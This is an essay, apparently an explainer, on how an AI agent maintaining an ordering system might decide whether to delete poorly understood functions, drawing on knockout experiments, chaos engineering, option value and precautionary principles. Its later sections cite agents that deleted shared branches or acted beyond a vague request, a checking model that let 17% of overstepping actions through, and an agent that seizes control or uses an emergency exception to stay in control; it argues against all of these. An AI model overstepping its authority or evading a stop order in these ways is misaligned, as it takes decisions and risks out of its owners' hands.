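When switching off a function causes no visible problem, people may conclude too quickly that nobody needs it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran similar tests on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in the Apple I. They wanted to know whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains could explain how the chip works. They simulated its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches), disabled them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

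| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One or two games failed to start | 385 |
| All three games failed to start | 1,560 |

The 45% of transistors that could each be disabled without breaking anything are unlikely to all be useless, because the chip's designers had to fit everything into a few thousand transistors. More likely, starting three games uses only part of what the chip can do. The simulator was too slow for anybody to play the games, and Jonas and Kording didn't test other programs. Their tests would therefore miss a transistor that matters only in a calculation these games never make while starting. Likewise, 90 ordinary days may not include a situation that needs `adjust_batch()`.

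Each test also disabled only one transistor. If two transistors can each do the other's job, the chip may work when one is disabled but fail when both are, so the experiment doesn't show that the chip would work with all 1,565 disabled. Similarly, an agent that switches off fifty functions one at a time, restoring each before the next test, can't conclude that it is safe to delete all fifty.

The failures were hard to interpret too. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to need. Similarly, if orders fail when the agent disables `adjust_batch()`, a program may be crashing because the function returns nothing, and the limits may still be pointless.

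A maintainer may not need to understand how a system works, only what is safe to remove, and disabling a part is the most direct way to test that. If the chip only ever had to start those three games, the results would be good evidence that it could do without any single one of the 1,565 transistors. The agent can therefore rely on a test that shows no failure to the extent that the test period included everything the system will have to do later. Jonas and Kording add that the tests would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. An agent can often do this in a copy of the system, for instance by running only the year-end job.

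### Causing faults on purpose

Some functions run only when something else fails, so watching normal operation will never reveal their purpose. Chaos engineering addresses this by causing failures deliberately. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that turns off the company's servers at random during working hours. Engineers choose a measure of normal service and predict that it will stay normal during a particular fault. They then cause the fault on a small scale and stop if the measure crosses a limit they set beforehand.

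Turning a service off can also expose hidden dependants. Google does this with Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs use. When Chubby has been more reliable than promised for a whole quarter, engineers take it down on purpose. Any team that assumed Chubby never fails finds out soon after making that mistake, while the dependency is still easy to fix.

The agent could test `adjust_batch()` by causing faults in a copy of the system and checking whether the function starts to run. It might make the supplier's system reject a large order or make the label printer return an error. It could also disable both `adjust_batch()` and the limit check at the payment stage to see whether they back each other up.

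The agent should rarely experiment on anything but a copy of the system. It needs explicit permission to inject faults into the live system, because doing so can harm people who have nothing to do with the unknown function, and nobody would expect it from an agent asked to cut costs. Fault injection is also limited to the faults that somebody thinks to cause, so an agent that doesn't know about the label printer won't test what happens when the printer fails.

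### An experiment for `adjust_batch()`

Suppose it is 30 November, the day after the surviving logs end. The agent can write characterisation tests and rehearse the year end in a copy of the system that day. If the function reduces any orders in the rehearsal, the agent can show the warehouse clerk a list of them and ask what would happen if they went out in full. The clerk's answer might make a live test unnecessary.

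If the rehearsal shows nothing, the agent can prepare a switch-off test, with the owner's permission. The test should include the table of limits, because the savings come from the table and another program may read it without calling `adjust_batch()`. The agent keeps a copy of the table, moves the original where other programs can't reach it, and records every attempt to read it.

The agent should also replace the function with a version that doesn't change any orders. If anything calls it, the new version records the caller, lists the orders that the old version would have cut, and holds those orders until a person decides what to do. Holding them is safer than letting them through, because someone can still stop an 800-unit order before it leaves the warehouse. It may also delay a customer's delivery, so the agent should arrange for someone to be available on 31 December to answer the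 alert. The agent's owner can end the test at any time by restoring the function and table together.

The test has to span the year end because a yearly job is most likely to run then. It also has to allow time for complaints. An order placed on 31 December might reach the warehouse on 4 January and the customer a week later, so the test should continue at least until the review on 15 January, and longer if the accounts department closes the year's accounts after that date.

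A rough calculation shows how much the dates matter. After the quiet logs, the agent put the chance that somebody needs the function at 0.11. Suppose that, if somebody does, there is a 60% chance that the need will arise between 1 December and 15 January, and a 90% chance that the agent will then hear about it. The test would reveal a need with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If nothing happens, the new probability is

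*P*(needed | no complaint) = (0.11 × 0.46) / (0.11 × 0.46 + 0.89) ≈ 0.05.

A test from 1 to 14 December might have only a 2% chance of revealing a need, and would leave the probability at about 0.11. The agent would risk disabling a live function and learn almost nothing.

Even after the longer test, the probability that somebody needs the function is far above the 0.4% threshold for deletion. To get below that threshold, the agent would need a test with about a 97% chance of revealing any need, and no six-week test can provide that if the function might be needed only in a rare emergency. The agent can instead leave the function off, keep the alert running, and move the code and table to a cheap archive. A mistake might then cost 2,000 dollars instead of 50,000. At the same saving of 200 dollars a year, the threshold rises to 200 / 2,200, or about 9%, so a 5% chance that somebody needs the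 function is low enough to leave it off.

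## Irreversible change and the precautionary principle

The company could accept a 5% chance that somebody needed `adjust_batch()` because it had an archived copy, but permanent deletion would have required far more certainty. An agent therefore has to be much surer before making a change that is hard to undo.

### Cost and time

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, in which case the useful question is how much money and time a reversal would take. He points out that every action is irreversible in a strict sense, because time runs in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend that afternoon working. But a lost forest can sometimes grow back if people spend enough money and wait long enough.

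For a maintainer, a change is irreversible in practice when nobody can undo it in time and at an acceptable cost. If the agent deletes the table of limits, for example, the company might be able to retype it from paper records in three months. That is quick enough if nobody needs the table for another year, but not if the accounts department discovers the loss on 31 December, when it needs the table.

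Many writers don't say what timescale they mean when they call a change irreversible. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that only about a quarter defined them. Some articles used "irreversible" for a change that would last longer than people could wait, and others for one that could never be reversed, such as the extinction of a species. An agent that reports a change as reversible should therefore say who could reverse it and how quickly.

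A single deletion can have some consequences that can be reversed and others that can't. A programmer who knew what `adjust_batch()` did could rewrite its 40 lines in an hour, but could recreate the table only if somebody remembered the numbers. If a restricted chemical has already reached a customer who shouldn't have it, restoring the code and the table won't help. The agent should judge the deletion by the worst consequence that nobody could reverse.

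Permanence alone is not a reason for caution. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody takes special precautions to prevent it. Similarly, an agent needs no special precautions to permanently delete a temporary file it made five minutes ago.

### How a reversible change hardens

A change that is easy to undo today may be hard to undo next year, because people and programs adapt to it. Suppose the agent switches off `adjust_batch()` on 1 December. The invented example below shows how restoring the function might become harder over time.

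| When somebody discovers the need | What has happened since | What restoring the function involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | Nothing | Switching it back on | $50 |
| Three weeks later | Customers have received confirmations for orders above the limit | Calling those customers and changing their orders | $5,000 |
| Six months later | The sales team has promised large deliveries, and a new program expects quantities exactly as customers entered them | Renegotiating the promises and rewriting the program | $30,000 |
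| Two years later | The last backup of the table has expired, and the database has a new format | Working out the limits again and rewriting the function | $100,000 |

Restoring a function six months after its removal is risky because the new program now depends on its absence. Knight Capital's engineers increased the firm's losses by reverting to older code that no longer suited the incoming orders. An agent that finds an archived function after two years should therefore test it as carefully as any other unfamiliar code.

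Energy policy provides a larger example. Gardiner (2004) observes that America's existing equipment made it hard for the country to meet its original emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol. But America had bought much of that equipment after committing in 1992 to stabilising emissions. The delay helped create the expense that people then cited as a reason for further delay. An agent could do the same by switching off a function, building new features that assume it is gone, and then describing the function as too difficult to restore.

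Leaving a function alone can also make it steadily harder to remove. If `adjust_batch()` ran on every order, more programs might come to rely on its results each month. Programs come to depend on a dormant function more slowly, so the company usually loses less by waiting.

The agent can slow this process by keeping the archived table longer than the longest cycle in the business, which for an ordering system probably means more than a year. It can also tell the people who build on the changed system that the change is provisional, and give them the date of the final decision.

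### Option value

A reversible choice is worth more when better information is expected. Someone might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine, for instance, because owning the land lets them mine it if the cost falls. The value of being able to decide later is called option value.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied this idea to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but logging it now removes the option of preserving it later. They should therefore count the loss of that option against logging. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

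Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value, and Sunstein quotes them. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The decision about `adjust_batch()` meets all three in November, as the year end approaches. If nobody recorded what happened in December, it would no longer meet the second condition.

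Some figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that permanently deleting the function and its table saves 2,000 dollars, or ten years of the table's cost, and that doing so wrongly costs 100,000 dollars. (The earlier figure of 50,000 assumed that the company could restore the function after the first complaints.) Suppose also, for the moment, that there is only a 1% chance that somebody needs it. Deleting it now is worth

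2,000 − 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 dollars,

while keeping it forever is worth nothing, so deletion looks like the better choice. But the company could also keep the function for one more year and then delete it if no need has appeared. If a year is long enough to reveal any need, this is worth

0.99 × 1,800 = 1,782 dollars,

because the company gives up only one year's saving. Deleting the function now is better than keeping it forever, but 782 dollars worse than waiting a year.

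This calculation doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke use the same reasoning to argue that option value supports precaution even for people who are not averse to risk.

Option value sometimes favours acting over leaving things as they are. Sunstein stresses that there may be irreversible losses on every side. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country that builds equipment to cut emissions can't get all of its money back either. Suppose the agent finds a function that sends customers' addresses to an unknown server every night. If the agent waits to learn more, strangers may receive another batch of addresses that the company can never recall. The agent can switch the function off now and back on tomorrow, so it should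 act first and investigate afterwards, provided it has the authority.

### What a test is worth

After 90 days of quiet logs, the agent put the chance that somebody needs `adjust_batch()` at about 0.1, not 0.01. It can delete the function now, leave it alone, or run a switch-off test first. Suppose the test costs 200 dollars, plus 5,000 if it shows that somebody needs the function and the company has to restore it. If the test always detects a need, the choices compare as follows.

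| Choice | Somebody needs the function (0.1) | Nobody does (0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it now | 2,000 − 100,000 = −98,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and delete it if no need appears | −200 − 5,000 = −5,200 | −200 + 2,000 = 1,800 | 1,100 |

Testing is the best choice because it gives the company a 90% chance of getting the saving without risking the large loss.

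The result is quite sensitive to the quality of the test. Suppose the test misses a real need 20% of the time, and the agent then deletes the function. Testing is now worth

0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × (0.8 × −5,200 + 0.2 × −98,200) = −760 dollars,

so leaving the function alone is best. In general, if the test misses a real need with probability *m*, testing is worth 1,100 − 9,300*m*. It breaks even when *m* is about 12%.

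If a test with a 20% miss rate finds nothing, there is still a 2.2% chance that somebody needs the function. Deleting it then would lose 174 dollars on average, so the agent should keep the function whatever the test shows. An investigation is worth its cost only if some possible result would change what the agent does next, so the agent has no reason to pay for this test.

The six-week test described earlier had a 54% chance of revealing a need, so it would miss one 46% of the time. Permanently deleting the function after such a test has an expected loss of about 3,200 dollars. Testing and then archiving it is worth about 1,000 dollars, whatever the miss rate, if the archive costs 100 dollars over ten years and the company can deal with any later need for the same 5,000 dollars. That estimate is too high if the cost of restoring the function grows over time, and it doesn't apply if the first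 missed need could hurt somebody.

The figures also limit how much the agent should spend on investigating the function. Even a perfect answer would be worth only 1,800 dollars, because it would let the company collect 2,000 dollars in nine cases out of ten. If several staff would have to spend days searching old records, it may be sensible to stop investigating and leave the function where it is.

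### Weak and strong precaution

The agent needs a rough probability to make these calculations. The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when nobody can supply one. Its general idea is that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof it will happen, but its many versions differ in how much they require.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle doesn't determine which measure to take.

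For `adjust_batch()`, the Rio version means the agent can't refuse to archive the table merely because nobody has proved that the limits matter. People have often demanded nearly complete proof before taking a precaution, although some critics call the weak version trivial because no reasonable person would demand complete proof. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos to people's lungs until science had established the connection. An agent makes a similar mistake if it deletes a function without keeping a copy because it found no proof that anybody uses it.

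In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin to define the principle, and they produced a strong version of it. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the cause. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In a software system, an agent that wants to delete a function would have to show that the deletion is safe.

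The agent could meet an agreed standard of proof, such as a rehearsal of the year end and a statement from the accounts department, since proving safety beyond all doubt would be impossible. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that the burden of proof also affects how hard people look for evidence. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but a reason not to if it may sell the product until somebody else proves harm. Similarly, an agent that gets credit for savings and may delete anything without a proven use has little reason to search for uses.

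Both versions are more demanding when a function might be a safety device. Suppose the agent also maintains the software for the warehouse's chemical store, and finds `stop_pump()`, which stops a pump when a sensor reads above 80. The function may prevent a toxic leak from reaching people in the loading bay, or it may be left over from an engineer's calibration of the sensor. Removing it would save 2,000 dollars. Under the Rio version, the agent can't cite its uncertainty as a reason to go without protection. Under the Wingspread version, the agent has to keep the function running until it can show that nobody needs it.

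### Leopold's rule

The American ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed a simpler rule, which doesn't require anyone to identify a threat first. In an essay published in 1953, after his death, he wrote that the first precaution of intelligent tinkering is to keep "every cog and wheel". He argued that nature had spent a very long time building something people liked but did not understand, so only a fool would throw away the parts that seemed useless.

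Leopold's rule is easier to follow for software than for wildlife in one respect, because an agent can easily copy 40 lines of code and a table, whereas conservationists can't store a species and reintroduce it ten years later. The agent can also record where the code and table fitted, which version of the database they used and what called them. It may then remove `adjust_batch()` from the live system without breaking the rule.

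However, Leopold's reason for the rule is weaker for code. Natural selection has tested living things for millions of years, whereas `adjust_batch()` may never have been through a clean-up. The rule can also conflict with other duties, such as a company's obligation to delete old customer data that an agent would otherwise archive.

The agent also can't tell from the rule which parts have to stay connected. An archived copy of `stop_pump()` doesn't protect someone in the loading bay during a leak. If a function's first missed run could injure someone, keeping it running matters much more than preserving its code.

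### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak versions but argues that the strong version gives no guidance. As he reads it, the strong version requires regulation even when the evidence of danger to people or nature is speculative, however expensive the regulation is. Because regulation creates risks too, the strong version ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

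One of his examples is a proposal to lower the legal limit on arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have been allowing more than 100 deaths a year. The stricter limit would cost over 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as six lives a year. Poorer people tend to be less healthy, and one disputed estimate is that every 7 million dollars of regulatory cost leads to one death. If so, the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Someone who had to avoid every possible risk to life could not choose either limit.

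Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable because people notice only some of the risks. For example, they care more about losses than about missed benefits, and they often overlook a rule's wider effects when they focus on a single danger.

The objection applies to `adjust_batch()`. If the agent deletes the function, a customer might receive more of a restricted chemical than the law allows. If the agent leaves it in place, somebody might refill its table with the wrong numbers and ruin the December orders. Switching it off as a test might let one dangerous order through. An agent that had to avoid every possible harm could not delete the function, leave it in place, or test it.

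This is a good objection to the principle as Sunstein defines it, but few of its defenders hold that version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself supports paying for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later, and taking special precautions against catastrophes.

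### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner replies by limiting when the principle applies. His version uses the maximin rule, under which people pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad.

Unrestricted maximin is far too cautious. In the table for `adjust_batch()`, the worst outcome is a loss of $98,000 for deleting the function, $5,200 for testing it, and zero for leaving it alone. Maximin therefore selects leaving it alone, even if the chance that somebody needed the function were one in a million.

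Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner would use the rule only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

- Nobody can give the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The choices that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
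- Those outcomes are realistic.

`adjust_batch()` doesn't meet these conditions if only money is at stake. The agent has a rough probability, and a large company could survive a loss of $100,000, so the agent should use the ordinary calculation and consider a test. If the function may enforce a legal limit on a dangerous chemical, the case for maximin is much stronger.

`stop_pump()` meets all four conditions. The agent has no good basis for assigning a probability, and the company should care little about 2,000 dollars compared with somebody's life. Removing the function could lead to a death, and a leak is a realistic danger in a store full of chemicals. Under maximin, the agent should therefore keep the function on. If the agent learned that the store had held only cardboard for ten years and that the sensor was no longer connected, the last condition would fail.

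Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy, because nearly every sensible rule recommends a precaution that costs almost nothing and reliably prevents a catastrophe. Gardiner's version is much less helpful when the precaution is expensive or dangerous. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's version as a general theory, but an agent can still use the four conditions as a checklist. Many decisions about possible safety devices are this easy, and an agent trying to cut costs might still get them wrong.

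Other cautious rules can lead to different choices than maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water, and the treatment might turn out to be useless or unnecessary. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is −12 without treatment and −17 with it, since the lake might die anyway. Minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best choice in hindsight, favors treatment, because treating the lake would fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by up to 7.

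An agent faces a similar choice when a system appears to be failing and the only available repair might do some damage. Telling it to be cautious doesn't settle whether it should attempt the repair.

### Steel's proportionality

Steel tries to answer Sunstein without restricting the principle to easy cases. Some defenders had suggested applying it only to harms for which there is a minimum amount of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution also meet that threshold.

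Steel's own account has three parts. The first is a general requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. The second is a template with three blanks, for the kind of harm, the strength of the evidence and the precaution. The third is proportionality, which limits how people may fill in the blanks. It requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the rule used to justify it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly ones.

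For `stop_pump()`, the agent could start with the rule "If an action might lead to serious injury, don't take it." This rules out deleting the function, and also switching it off in the live system as a test, since a leak might occur during the test. The rule allows leaving the function on as long as the function itself can't hurt anyone.

But suppose the same pump might also supply the fire sprinklers. If the function stops the pump during a fire, people could die, so the rule now also counts against leaving the function on. Steel's method is to require stronger evidence until the rule no longer counts against its own precaution. The agent might require documentary evidence of a danger, such as a wiring diagram, rather than act on a mere possibility. If the diagram shows that the pump serves only the chemical line, the revised rule supports leaving the function on. If the evidence of danger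 is equally good for both choices, the rule can't justify either, and the agent needs somebody who knows the building.

Leaving `adjust_batch()` in place and replacing it with a version that holds large orders could both pass the consistency test. If both do, the agent should prefer the one with fewer drawbacks. It can't switch the function off if doing so might allow an illegal sale, because the precautionary rule would count against that too.

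This answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, but it leaves much to judgement. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, complains that terms such as "irreversible" and "catastrophic" remain unclear. Steel seems to call damage irreversible if recovery takes a long time, and Manson asks how long is too long. An agent needs the system's owner to set that limit in days or dollars.

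Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because it lets precaution influence the scientific evidence, the choice of rule and the final decision. An agent can easily make this mistake. If it raises its estimate for `adjust_batch()` from 0.1 to 0.3 to be safe, even a perfect switch-off test goes from gaining 1,100 dollars to losing 300, and the agent rejects a useful test. It would do better to report its honest estimate and apply any extra caution once, where the owner can see it.

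### Unknown probabilities

The agent often doesn't need a precise probability. If the switch-off test is reliable, then on the figures for `adjust_batch()` the agent should delete the function when the chance that somebody needs it is below about 0.2%, test when the chance is between 0.2% and 26%, and leave the function alone when the chance is higher. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 1% and 20% should still test.

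When an agent knows nothing about whether a function is still needed and treats every possibility as equally likely, the probability it assigns depends on how it lists the possibilities. If it lists "somebody needs it" and "nobody needs it", the probability that somebody needs it is one half. But if it lists four possible reasons for the function (a supplier's limit, a legal cap, a fault in the label printer and an old promotion), and only the promotion has lapsed, that probability is three quarters. Hansson warns that treating unknown probabilities as if they were known can create an illusion of control.

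The problem is worse when the threshold is very low. Suppose the company values preventing a death at 10 million dollars, and somebody will die if the agent wrongly removes `stop_pump()`. A saving of 2,000 dollars justifies removal only if the chance that somebody needs the function is below 1 in 5,000. If the agent estimates that chance at 1 in 10,000, then by expected value it should remove the function.

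But the agent may have misunderstood the system. If there is a 1% chance that it has, and in that case a 1 in 10 chance that somebody needs the function, the overall probability that somebody needs it rises to about 1 in 900. The expected loss is then about 11,000 dollars, so the agent should keep the function. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 15,000 similar judgements without a mistake to show that its error rate was below 1 in 5,000, and no maintainer is likely to have such a record for safety devices.

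In this case, expected value and precaution lead to the same decision once the calculation includes the agent's fallibility. They can still lead to different decisions when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is that people can't give precise probabilities and should therefore decide pessimistically. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

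Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake really were 1 in 10,000 for each safety function, and that 500 companies each removed one. Together they would save a million dollars against an expected loss of half a million, so expected value favours removal. But there would be about a 5% chance that someone died. The companies would receive the savings, while the people in the loading bays would bear the risk without having agreed to it. That seems a good reason to refuse, and simply adding up gains and losses leaves it out.

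This argument is much weaker for ordinary business functions. Suppose an agent saves a million dollars by deleting 500 functions, and each deletion has a 0.2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The agent will probably make at least one mistake, but the expected loss is only $100,000. A company that can absorb a few such losses should accept them, although a small firm that one mistake would bankrupt has good reason to be stricter.

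Some philosophers doubt that any precautionary rule can be fully rational. Martin Peterson argued that every serious version conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders replied that Peterson assumed people know more than they do in the cases the principle is meant for. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases where people can't give probabilities or compare the values at stake, so the defenders' reply no longer looks sufficient.

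The agent can decide about `stop_pump()` without resolving this dispute. Removing the function would save little and could kill someone, and the agent's estimate of that risk is too unreliable to justify removal. It should leave the function running, look for the wiring diagram, and ask the person responsible for the chemical store what happens when the sensor passes 80.

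## Authority, and when to ask

Most of the calculations so far end with an action, such as switching `adjust_batch()` off and archiving its table, and assume that the agent is allowed to take it. But an agent can have the password to a system and a good argument for changing it without having permission to do so.

### Access, reasons and authority

An agent has access to a function if its account lets it change the code. It has a reason to make a change if the change would probably do more good than harm. It has authority if somebody entitled to decide about the system has allowed the change.

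Access, a favourable calculation and authority can each occur without the others. The agent may have access only because of a careless setting. It may calculate that archiving the table is the better option by 1,000 dollars, though nobody has approved doing so. The head of accounts may have the authority to decide about the table but no login and no idea what it contains.

An agent should wait for permission even when its reasoning seems sound. The company will bear the loss if the agent is wrong, so the company should choose which risks to take. The owner may also know something that appears in no record, such as a government inspection planned for January. And the owner needs the agent's limits to hold when the two disagree, so an agent that respects those limits only when it agrees with them gives the owner no protection.

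An agent can't get authority from text inside the system either. Suppose a comment above the function reads "safe to delete after March". Under the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority gives an instruction that delegates it to them. The comment is useful evidence of what a programmer once thought, but the agent still needs the owner's permission to delete the function.

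### What a vague request authorises

The company asked the agent to cut running costs and didn't mention `adjust_batch()`. Someone has to decide how much a request like that permits.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict rule. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised "until the user says otherwise," even if the action relates to the user's goal.

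Two of the cases behind this rule resemble the ordering system. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An instruction to "cut the running cost" likewise authorises the agent to look for savings, but not to delete a function it found while looking.

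The rule would make an agent useless if it applied to every choice, because even a small repair involves dozens of decisions that nobody requested. Anthropic therefore lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without this check, since programmers can review and reverse those edits. The agent could remove the 40 lines from a working copy of the code without special approval, but it would need approval to delete the database table or install the new version on the live system. This distinction is sensible, provided that nobody treats the edit to the working copy as permission to take the other steps.

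The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the second model into a bad decision. This also keeps the second model from treating the agent's reasons as permission, since a persuasive case for deleting the table doesn't show that the owner agreed to it.

Recognising consent is still difficult. In a test on 52 real actions in which agents had gone too far, the full check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action, such as a user's earlier approval of a similar one. An owner's permission to archive a table of old promotions last week does not cover archiving the table of limits today.

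### What developers ask of their models

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on the limits beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 text requires the agent and its user to share a clear scope that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. For the cost-cutting job, the scope might let the agent read all the code and move log files to cheaper storage, but require approval before it disables any function.

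Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The agent may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, and any agent it delegates to has the same limits. Within the scope, it should prefer easily reversed actions, and it should consider making a backup and rehearsing before an irreversible step. In one example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the agent offers to archive them instead. An agent following this guidance would make a similar offer about the table behind `adjust_batch()`.

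OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the earlier edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. However, the duty to control side effects changed from a root-level rule, which no user can override, to a user-level rule, which a user can override explicitly. An owner could presumably tell the agent to delete unused functions without keeping backups. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

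A related root-level rule requires the agent to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This matters for an inherited system because a function with an empty table and no calls for 90 days could easily make a live system look like an abandoned test copy.

Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new edition of the Model Spec also has a section on human oversight, which requires models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intended.

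Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) generally favours good values over strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It says rules make most sense when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Permanently deleting something that nobody understands seems to meet the first two conditions, so even this approach gives good reason for a fixed rule that the agent must ask first.

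The difference between the companies shows up when a scope permits something the owner didn't foresee. Even then, the agent should probably ask under either text, because OpenAI also wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. Suppose the agent may "archive unused tables" and finds a hint that one of them holds legal limits. A rigid rule-follower would archive it, while an agent with good judgement would realise that the owner hadn't considered this case.

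These texts state what the companies want. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. (How often agents overstep in practice is a matter for experiments.)

### Control without permission

An agent can also control a system without authorization. It may have seized control, or it may have found a password while looking for savings and used it to enter the chemical store's system. Its authorization might have expired last week, or the person who assigned the work might have had no right to do so.

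An agent that has taken over a system has no right to experiment on its unknown functions, however careful it is. Taking a snapshot first makes an experiment less dangerous but doesn't authorise it. The owner might find the results useful, but that doesn't justify the experiment either, because the owner can order it later.

The agent should stop work as soon as it realises it lacks permission, and avoid doing new harm. It should tell the owner how it got in, what it read and what it changed, then give up its access. The owner can then change the passwords and decide what happens next.

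If an agent has made unauthorised changes, giving the owner a list of them, with a suggested way to reverse each, is more useful than tidying up first. Undoing the changes would be a further unauthorised action and could overwrite corrections that other people have made since. Deleting the agent's own files could also destroy evidence that the owner needs.

The difficult case is when the agent would do damage by stopping. Suppose the agent has replaced the program that reads the sensor in the chemical store and now decides when to call `stop_pump()`. If the agent simply exits, nothing will stop the pump when the reading passes 80.

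Someone who has taken a car without permission has no right to drive it, but on a motorway they should steer to the side of the road and stop rather than let go of the wheel. Similarly, the agent should keep reading the sensor and stopping the pump at 80, alert the person responsible immediately, and hand over as soon as somebody can take control. It should change nothing else. If it becomes convinced that 75 would be a safer threshold, it should say so in its report and leave the threshold at 80.

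An agent could abuse this exception to stay in control, since almost any shutdown causes some inconvenience. The exception should therefore cover only specific, serious and imminent harm, and allow only the least action that prevents it. The owner must also be able to end the exception. If the person responsible for the store orders the agent to stop, the agent should warn them that nothing else is reading the sensor, and then obey.

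Obeying an order to stop could turn out badly if the person giving it is wrong. The argument for obeying anyway is that a mistaken agent may give the same warning as one that is right about the danger, so people need a stop order that works on both. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop, even when it is confident in its reasoning.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

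So far, the case for asking has depended on who is entitled to decide. A mathematical argument also supports asking, even for an agent that has full authority and cares only about doing well.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice after trying one.

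No strategy can guarantee better than a coin toss here, however intelligent the agent is. If the agent chooses the first action with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability *q* when that action leads to Heaven and 1 − *q* when the other one does. One of these probabilities is always at most one half.

Deleting the only copy of the table of limits is a milder problem of this kind, because the agent has some evidence about the outcome and can leave the table alone. But the deletion is permanent, so the agent can't try it, see what happens, and then choose again.

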